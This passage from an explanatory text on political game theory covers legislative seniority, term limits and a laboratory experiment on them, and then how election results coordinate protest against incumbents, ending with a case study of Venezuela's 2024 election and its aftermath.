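In McKelvey and Riezman's model, legislators vote on seniority every session, so their districts face a coordination problem. Ranking members individually, as committees of the US Congress traditionally do, brings districts closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If one district keeps its member while all the others elect newcomers, that member ranks first, and in the ranked example the district gets 5 a session instead of an average of 4. A senior district should therefore keep its member whatever the others do if a newcomer would be worth less than 1 a session to it, so mildly dissatisfied senior districts are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a newcomer would be worth between 1 and 3, the district's choice depends on what it expects the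 others to do, and senior districts again face a coordination problem.

### Term limits as a joint commitment

In the coordination problem, districts would have to act together only once. It would be enough for a campaign to convince a majority of districts that the others were about to replace their members, and none would then want to go back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each district wants to keep its own senior member while the others give up theirs, so a term limit has to bind every district and stay in force.

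Between 1990 and 1995, 23 US states passed term limits for their members of Congress. Rodet reports that these states used trigger clauses, which delayed the limits until a certain number of other states had adopted them. The clauses confirm that states did not want to give up seniority alone, but they would make sense in either a prisoner's dilemma or a game with more than one equilibrium. The other 27 states passed no limits, which Rodet interprets as free riding. That would point to a prisoner's dilemma, although voters in some of those states may have been content with their members. The Supreme Court struck down state limits on congressional terms in 1995, so it is unknown whether the remaining states would have followed.

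A term limit also affects elections before it forces anyone out, because voters who dismiss a senior member give up fewer years of seniority. Rodet's model has three periods, and only districts with senior members receive a transfer. Suppose voters do not discount the future and think that a newcomer has an even chance of gaining seniority after one term. Without a limit, they keep a senior member who opposes them on policy if the harm they see in this is less than 67% of the benefit they get from the transfer. If a limit will remove her after two periods, the threshold falls to 50%. Some districts therefore become willing to dismiss her, but under a two-term limit others still keep members they oppose in order to receive the transfer. The limit also removes members whom voters would like to keep and creates the last-term problem that Barro described.

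### A laboratory legislature

An earlier draft by Rodet, *Voter Behavior and Seniority Advantage in Pork Barrel Politics* (2011), describes an experiment at Florida State University with eight sessions and 150 participants. Most sessions had three districts with three voters each, and six legislators competed for three seats. Voters started each period with about 50 cents. If the legislators passed a tax, it took all of this money and gave 75 cents to each voter in a district with a senior member and nothing to the rest. Seniority was assigned at random at first and then depended on consecutive periods in office.

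Rodet tested whether voters would give up this money for a principle. After five periods with taxes alone, legislators also voted on whether a $2 donation went to a pro-choice or a pro-life organisation. Rodet had surveyed the participants beforehand and started each district with a legislator who disagreed with most of its voters about abortion. Participants played ten periods without term limits and ten in which legislators had to leave after two consecutive periods. Some sessions reversed the order.

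| Re-election rate | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes only | 94% | 65% |
| No term limit, voted with the district on abortion | 98% | 72% |
| No term limit, voted against the district | 91% | 36% |
| Term limit, voted with the district | 98% | 71% |
| Term limit, voted against the district | 88% | 31% |

Voters cared about abortion, since opposing them on it halved a junior member's chance of re-election. But they almost always re-elected a senior member who did the same. Chance had determined who was senior at the start, so greater ability is unlikely to explain the senior members' advantage, though that explanation is hard to rule out in real elections. Junior members lost about a third of the time even when abortion was not at stake, which contradicts the prediction that voters always re-elect incumbents but fits Eguia and Shepsle's observation that the most junior districts have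 little to lose.

Legislators exploited their position less than the theory predicts. Without term limits, senior members who disagreed with their districts voted against them 42% of the time, compared with 10% for junior members. The tax should always have passed, because senior members held the majority and their voters gained from it. It passed 81% of the time in the first phase and 65% when the donation was added, perhaps because some legislators thought it unfair to leave other voters with nothing.

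Senior members who had opposed their districts won re-election almost as often with term limits (88%) as without them (91%). Rodet estimates that a limit made voters who did not always vote the same way about 31 percentage points less likely to vote for such a member, but this rarely changed the majority in a district. Limits improved representation mainly by forcing members out. The share of voters with a senior member who agreed with them rose from 14% to 31%. The draft calls term limits a weak mechanism, while the published version, *Voter Behavior, Term Limits, and Seniority Advantage in Pork-Barrel Politics* (2014), describes them as "effective, but not infallible".

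The experiment shows that people will keep a senior member they disagree with when they know exactly what seniority is worth. Rodet imposed the seniority system, so the experiment did not test whether legislators would have adopted one. Rodet also did not measure what voters expected other districts to do, so we cannot tell whether they faced a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Do senior members bring more money home?

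Real voters have a reason to protect seniority only if it benefits their district. Rodet cites a 1997 study by Alvarez and Saving, which found that members of certain congressional committees, including those on appropriations, taxation, agriculture and the armed services, brought significantly more spending to their districts. Senator Robert Byrd, a well-known example, had federal agencies move facilities from Washington to West Virginia. But a seat on a powerful committee is not the same as seniority, and members may seek seats on committees that already spend heavily in their districts.

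Seniority may also give members less influence over policy than it used to. LegBranch, a website about Congress, argues in *The value of seniority in today's House of Representatives* that senior members' expertise does little to advance their own policy aims, because information is now easy to get and parties constrain how members vote. This does not settle whether senior members can still direct money to their districts.

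Election results give the theory only limited support. In 2012, voters re-elected 91% of the incumbents who ran for the House and Senate, although 82% of Americans disapproved of Congress. Voters caught in a seniority trap would behave like this, but so would voters who liked their own member and disliked everyone else's. Gowrisankaran, Mitchell and Moro (2003), in *Why Do Incumbent Senators Win?*, tried to separate the possible causes using the election histories of US senators. In their preliminary results, longer tenure had a small or even negative effect on re-election, whereas a senator's advantage should have grown with each term if seniority were the main reason for winning. They found instead that incumbents won because they were better than the average candidate and faced weak challengers.

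Sudden deaths in office would be better evidence on spending, because they end a member's seniority for reasons unrelated to the district's needs or the voters' opinion of her. If federal money for the district then fell relative to similar districts, and recovered as the new member gained seniority, voters would have had good reason to keep the old member.

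## Whether a losing incumbent leaves: election results as a signal for protest

The models of voters and legislators so far assume that an incumbent who loses an election leaves office. No outside authority enforces this, and an incumbent who commands the police and the army may be able to ignore the result. One explanation for why losers usually leave is that staying would lead citizens to protest together. Protest, like the backing game, is a coordination game in which each player needs a reason to expect the others to join, but here the players are trying to bring the incumbent down.

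### Why citizens who can rebel still need elections

Fearon (2011) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that elections supply that reason. Everyone knows when the next election is due and what the rules are, so everyone notices if the incumbent cancels or blatantly rigs it. The votes also combine what individual citizens know about the government's performance.

But if the threat of rebellion can force a ruler to hold elections, why can't citizens use the same threat to demand good government directly? The working-paper version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), addresses this question with a series of models in which a ruler divides a budget each year between the citizens and himself. We can illustrate them with the budget of 12 and discount factor of 0.75 from the performance-standard example. If everyone sees the whole division, citizens can secure 9 a year without elections. They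 all rebel if the ruler cheats even one of them, because they expect that nobody will defend them later if they let it pass.

In a large country, people know what they received but not what others received. Suppose also that nobody notices a protest by one person. The ruler can then cheat each citizen safely, and Fearon proves that citizens get nothing in any equilibrium in which no protests occur. Elections restore the full 9, because each citizen votes against a ruler who has cheated her, and all citizens rebel if the ruler cancels the vote or stays after losing it.

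Elections also let citizens remove a ruler without rebelling when they can't tell theft from bad luck. Suppose that good policy produces good results 80% of the time and that rebelling lowers a citizen's payoff by 5. Without elections, she has to rebel after every bad year to deter theft, and her payoff averages 4.76 a year. With elections, she can tell the ruler to leave and would rebel only if he refused, so he leaves peacefully and her average rises to 5.76.

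Citizens in these models rebel because they would otherwise lose their collective reputation for resisting. But Fearon admits that nobody in a large population would notice if one person stayed at home. He suggests that the players might be organised groups, or that a protest might become so large that joining it is safe and even fun, as in Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004.

The published article considers two further threats, one of which is that a faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing. The working paper sets out an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski about when this is likely. If fighting destroys 20% of the value of government and the incumbent's party would win a fight 90% of the time, the party prefers elections only if it expects to win at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. Fearon objects that a coin flip would share power just as well, so this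 argument doesn't explain why anyone would hold elections. But he agrees in the article that a party system in which today's losers may win later can lead a faction with an army to accept defeat, although voters then have less control over politicians.

The other threat is subtle fraud. If some citizens think the incumbent cheated and others don't, they are back to guessing about one another.

### Which results allow two levels of protest

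Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, ask when citizens can enforce a rule such as requiring an incumbent to leave if she wins less than 50% of the vote. In their model, the election result is public information about the incumbent's popularity and has no legal force. After seeing it, she can step down. If she stays, citizens decide whether to protest, and she sees the size of the protest and again chooses whether to step down.

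In a numerical example, holding on is worth 1 to the incumbent, minus the share of citizens who protest. Leaving at once is worth 0.8, and leaving after a protest is worth 0.8 minus a fifth of that share. Once a protest has begun, she therefore leaves if more than 25% of citizens have joined it.

Protesting has a cost of 1. A citizen who dislikes the incumbent by an amount d gets satisfaction worth d from joining a protest even if it fails. If a protest succeeds, he gets 3d for having joined it and d if he stayed at home. He therefore protests whatever happens if d is above 1, and never if it is below 0.5. In between, he protests only if success is likely enough. People's feelings about the incumbent follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those who like her vote for her. If the result reveals her popularity exactly, it has these consequences:

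| Incumbent's vote | Protest whatever happens | Protest if they expect success | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 51% | Leaves |
| 40% | 23% | 40% | Leaves |
| 45% | 19% | 35% | Leaves or stays |
| 50% | 16% | 31% | Leaves or stays |
| 55% | 13% | 27% | Leaves or stays |
| 60% | 11% | 23% | Stays |

At 30%, the committed opponents alone are enough to remove her. At 60%, too few people would protest even if they all expected to succeed. A high-protest and a low-protest equilibrium both exist for results between 37% and 57%. Between 37% and 44%, she leaves at once in either case, because even the smaller protest would leave her worse off than going. Between 44% and 57%, her decision depends on which protest she expects. At 50%, if she expects the larger one, which would force her out, she leaves immediately and keeps her 0.8. If she expects the smaller one, she stays and gets 0.84.

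Citizens could therefore enforce any dividing line between 44% and 57%, such as 47% or 55%, by protesting against anyone who falls below it. The law makes 50% a focal point, because each citizen can expect the others to protest against an incumbent who has broken a rule they all know. Little and colleagues add that a majority rule has the advantage of keeping popular leaders in office without a protest.

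The majority rule can still hold after moderate changes. If the cost of protesting rises by a fifth, the range becomes 36% to 53%, which still includes 50%. If it rises by half, perhaps because the police become more violent, the range falls to between 26% and 47%. An incumbent with 48% can then stay in office, even if citizens strongly believe in the majority rule.

### Why a less informative result weakens the rule

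If fraud or biased turnout makes the result a poor guide to the incumbent's popularity, a citizen who sees 48% can't tell how many others dislike her, so he relies more on his own opinion of her. As in the backing game with private signals, this can leave only one equilibrium. That was useful in the backing game because we could predict the outcome, but it is a problem here because citizens can't use the law to choose between two levels of protest if only one is possible.

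In the illustration, suppose citizens have no other public information. If the error in the result has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, both levels of protest are possible only for results between about 46% and 52%. If the standard deviation is above about 8 points, each result has a single level of protest. At 10 points, the incumbent leaves if her result is below about 53%. Raising the cost of protesting by a fifth lowers this cutoff to about 47%. The legal threshold does not affect either cutoff.

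Little and colleagues call turnover of this kind "semi-democratic". It often involves large protests, because an incumbent who gets a middling result doesn't know how many people will turn out and may stay in the hope that few do. When the result is precise, she has less reason to gamble, and the threat of protest can make her leave even though only committed opponents take part. This fits the contrast between George H. W. Bush, who conceded in 1992, and Eduard Shevardnadze, who resigned as president of Georgia in 2003 only after crowds protested against a fraudulent election. But these cases inspired the model, so they can't also test it. A quiet concession is also hard to interpret, because a politician who respects the rules would concede even without a threat of protest.

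In an earlier draft, Little and colleagues find that polarisation can also remove the second equilibrium, because people who feel strongly about the incumbent act on those feelings whatever they expect others to do.

Information about fraud can restore the legal rule. In an extension of the model, citizens see a report on how much the incumbent cheated, perhaps from journalists or foreign observers. A report of more fraud increases protest because it implies that she is less popular than the result suggests. Any accurate report also makes the result easier to interpret, which can bring back the two levels of protest that the rule needs. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* finds that post-election protests are more likely and last longer after international observers criticise an election. This agrees with the model, although observers presumably criticise the worst elections, which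 might have provoked protests anyway.

### Protesters and officers respond to the same news

In Little and colleagues' model, the incumbent alone decides whether to hold on. In practice, she also needs police and soldiers who will face the crowds, and they have a coordination problem of their own. To illustrate Tyson and Smith's model, suppose that a regime's own capacity is 0.1, full support from its adherents would add 0.5, and 40% of opponents rebel. The regime survives if 80% of adherents support it (0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, above 0.4) but falls if only 40% do (0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, below 0.4), even though the protest is the same size.

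The two problems affect each other. Officers are less willing to defend the regime if they expect a large protest, and citizens are more willing to protest if they expect officers to desert. Tyson and Smith find that both groups therefore respond equally to public news, even if one is much better informed. Even a general with good intelligence reports has to pay attention to an election result, because ordinary citizens have less private information and rely heavily on the result, and the general has to consider how they will react.

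A regime therefore can't secure its officers' loyalty just by assuring them in private that it is strong. It also has to convince the public, so an incumbent has a reason to announce a clear victory even if the officers know the true count. The announcement would work only if citizens found it informative, or at least took it as a sign that the officers were remaining loyal.

The link can also produce several equilibria when one group matters much more than the other. If the regime's survival depends mostly on its adherents, opponents care mainly about what the adherents will do. A regime that relies almost entirely on its army might therefore survive or fall after the same election result, depending on what its officers expect of one another. The officers face the same problem as officials deciding whether to carry out an illegal order.

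### Foreign visits as signals of security

Foreign governments can also influence what citizens expect. In *A global game of diplomacy*, Malis and Smith (2019) start by noting that US presidents spend about a third of their days on diplomatic visits. They argue that such a visit gives the host, among other things, public evidence that a well-informed outsider expects him to stay in power.

In one model, a foreign leader who visits receives a concession, such as an arms contract, if the host survives. If the host falls, the visitor's reputation suffers. With a concession worth 2 and a reputational loss of 6, a visit is worthwhile only if the host's chance of survival is above 6/(2 + 6) = 75%. Citizens understand this, so a visit makes them more pessimistic about a rebellion's chances. Each citizen also knows that the others have become more pessimistic, and is discouraged further. Any money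 or weapons that come with the visit also strengthen the host directly.

Foreign leaders choose hosts who are already secure, so visited leaders would stay in office longer even if visits had no effect. A simple comparison of leaders who did and did not receive visits would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a visit.

Malis and Smith find that if the foreign leader knows the regime's strength very accurately, there is only one equilibrium, in which citizens rebel if he stays away and don't if he visits. Precise public information usually makes several equilibria possible. It doesn't here because the leader chooses whether to send the signal and loses by backing a regime that falls. The United States seems to have taken this risk seriously in Nicaragua. It supported the Somoza regime covertly until the regime fell in 1979, but top-level visits stopped after 1973.

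Recognising the winner of a disputed election is a similar gamble, but with less to lose. If the reputational loss in the example were 0.5 instead of 6, the foreign leader would visit even a host with only a 20% chance of survival. Citizens should therefore learn less from the support of a close ally that risks little.

### Venezuela's 2024 election

Venezuela voted on 28 July 2024. President Nicolás Maduro's main opponent was Edmundo González, a retired diplomat who stood because the authorities had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado. The candidate with the most votes would win, with no second round.

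Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared Maduro the winner. It did not publish results for individual polling stations. But each voting machine prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses can ask for a copy. Opposition volunteers collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines and put them online:

| Source | Maduro | González |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, first announcement (80% of results) | 51.2% | 44.2% |
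| Electoral council, 2 August (97% of results) | 52.0% | 43.2% |
| Opposition's tally sheets (over 80% of machines) | 30% | 67% |

The missing sheets could not plausibly have changed the winner. If the available sheets cover 80% of the votes, González's 37-point lead on them equals about 30% of all votes cast, which is more than the 20% that were missing. A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample of the available sheets and found that they had the security features of the originals. The Carter Center, which observed the election, said it could not be considered democratic. The false total seems to have come from the national count, so Maduro did not need thousands of local agents to commit fraud.

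Protests began on 29 July and spread across the country, including to poor neighbourhoods that had long supported the government. The military leadership declared loyalty to Maduro. Police, soldiers and armed government supporters broke up the protests, and about 25 people died. The government said it had arrested more than 2,000 people. Large protests soon became rare. The Supreme Court endorsed the official result in August, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

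### How well the models fit Venezuela

Fearon's account explains the timing of the protests. The announcement reached everyone at the same moment and contradicted what many had seen at their own polling stations. The tally sheets then had the same role as the fraud report in Little and colleagues' model, but they can't have started the protests, which began before the opposition had put most of the sheets online.

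The sheets should also have made the rule easier to enforce, because they showed citizens fairly precisely how unpopular Maduro was. In the illustration, an incumbent with 30% of the vote leaves at once. But Maduro stayed, which can be explained in the model in at least three ways.

Protest in Venezuela may have been too dangerous. If protesting is twice as dangerous as in the illustration, an incumbent with 30% can either stay or leave, depending on whether people expect the larger or the smaller protest. If it is three times as dangerous, only the smaller protest is possible and she stays. Venezuelans may therefore have been in a low-protest equilibrium when a high-protest one was also possible, or low protest may have been the only equilibrium. We can't tell which from the number of people who turned out, because we don't know how many more would have joined if they had expected to win.

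Maduro may also have had too much to lose by leaving. The United States had indicted him on drug-trafficking charges in 2020, so he could expect prosecution if he lost power. If leaving at once is worth 0.3 to the incumbent in the illustration instead of 0.8, he leaves only when more than 87.5% of citizens protest. A credible amnesty might then do more to persuade him to leave than a larger protest would.

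The army may instead have made the decisive choice. Fearon's warning about a faction that would rather fight fits the events well, and Tyson and Smith's model explains how the officers' loyalty and the decline of the protests could have reinforced each other. But officers who had profited from Maduro's rule, or who feared punishment under a new government, might have defended him whatever they expected their colleagues to do. To show that the officers faced a coordination problem, we would need evidence that some were willing to desert but held back because they thought the others would not. Public declarations of loyalty can't show this, since a wavering officer would have made one too.

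Russia, China and Iran quickly congratulated Maduro, while the United States said that González had won the most votes. Maduro's allies risked little by supporting him, so by Malis and Smith's reasoning, Venezuelans should not have learned much about his chances from their congratulations.

Maduro eventually lost power when the United States attacked Venezuela and captured him on 3 January 2026, according to Gestión's *Delcy Rodríguez sobre captura de Maduro* (2026). None of these models includes foreign military intervention, so his fall is not evidence that the voters' threat worked. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. More than eight months later, Rey Maté (2026) reported in *Sin elecciones a la vista* that no election was in sight and that Washington did not consider the country ready for one. Machado was still trying to return to Venezuela that September, while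 Rodríguez negotiated with Donald Trump, according to El Plural's *Machado, Maduro y la eterna espera de la oposición venezolana* (2026).
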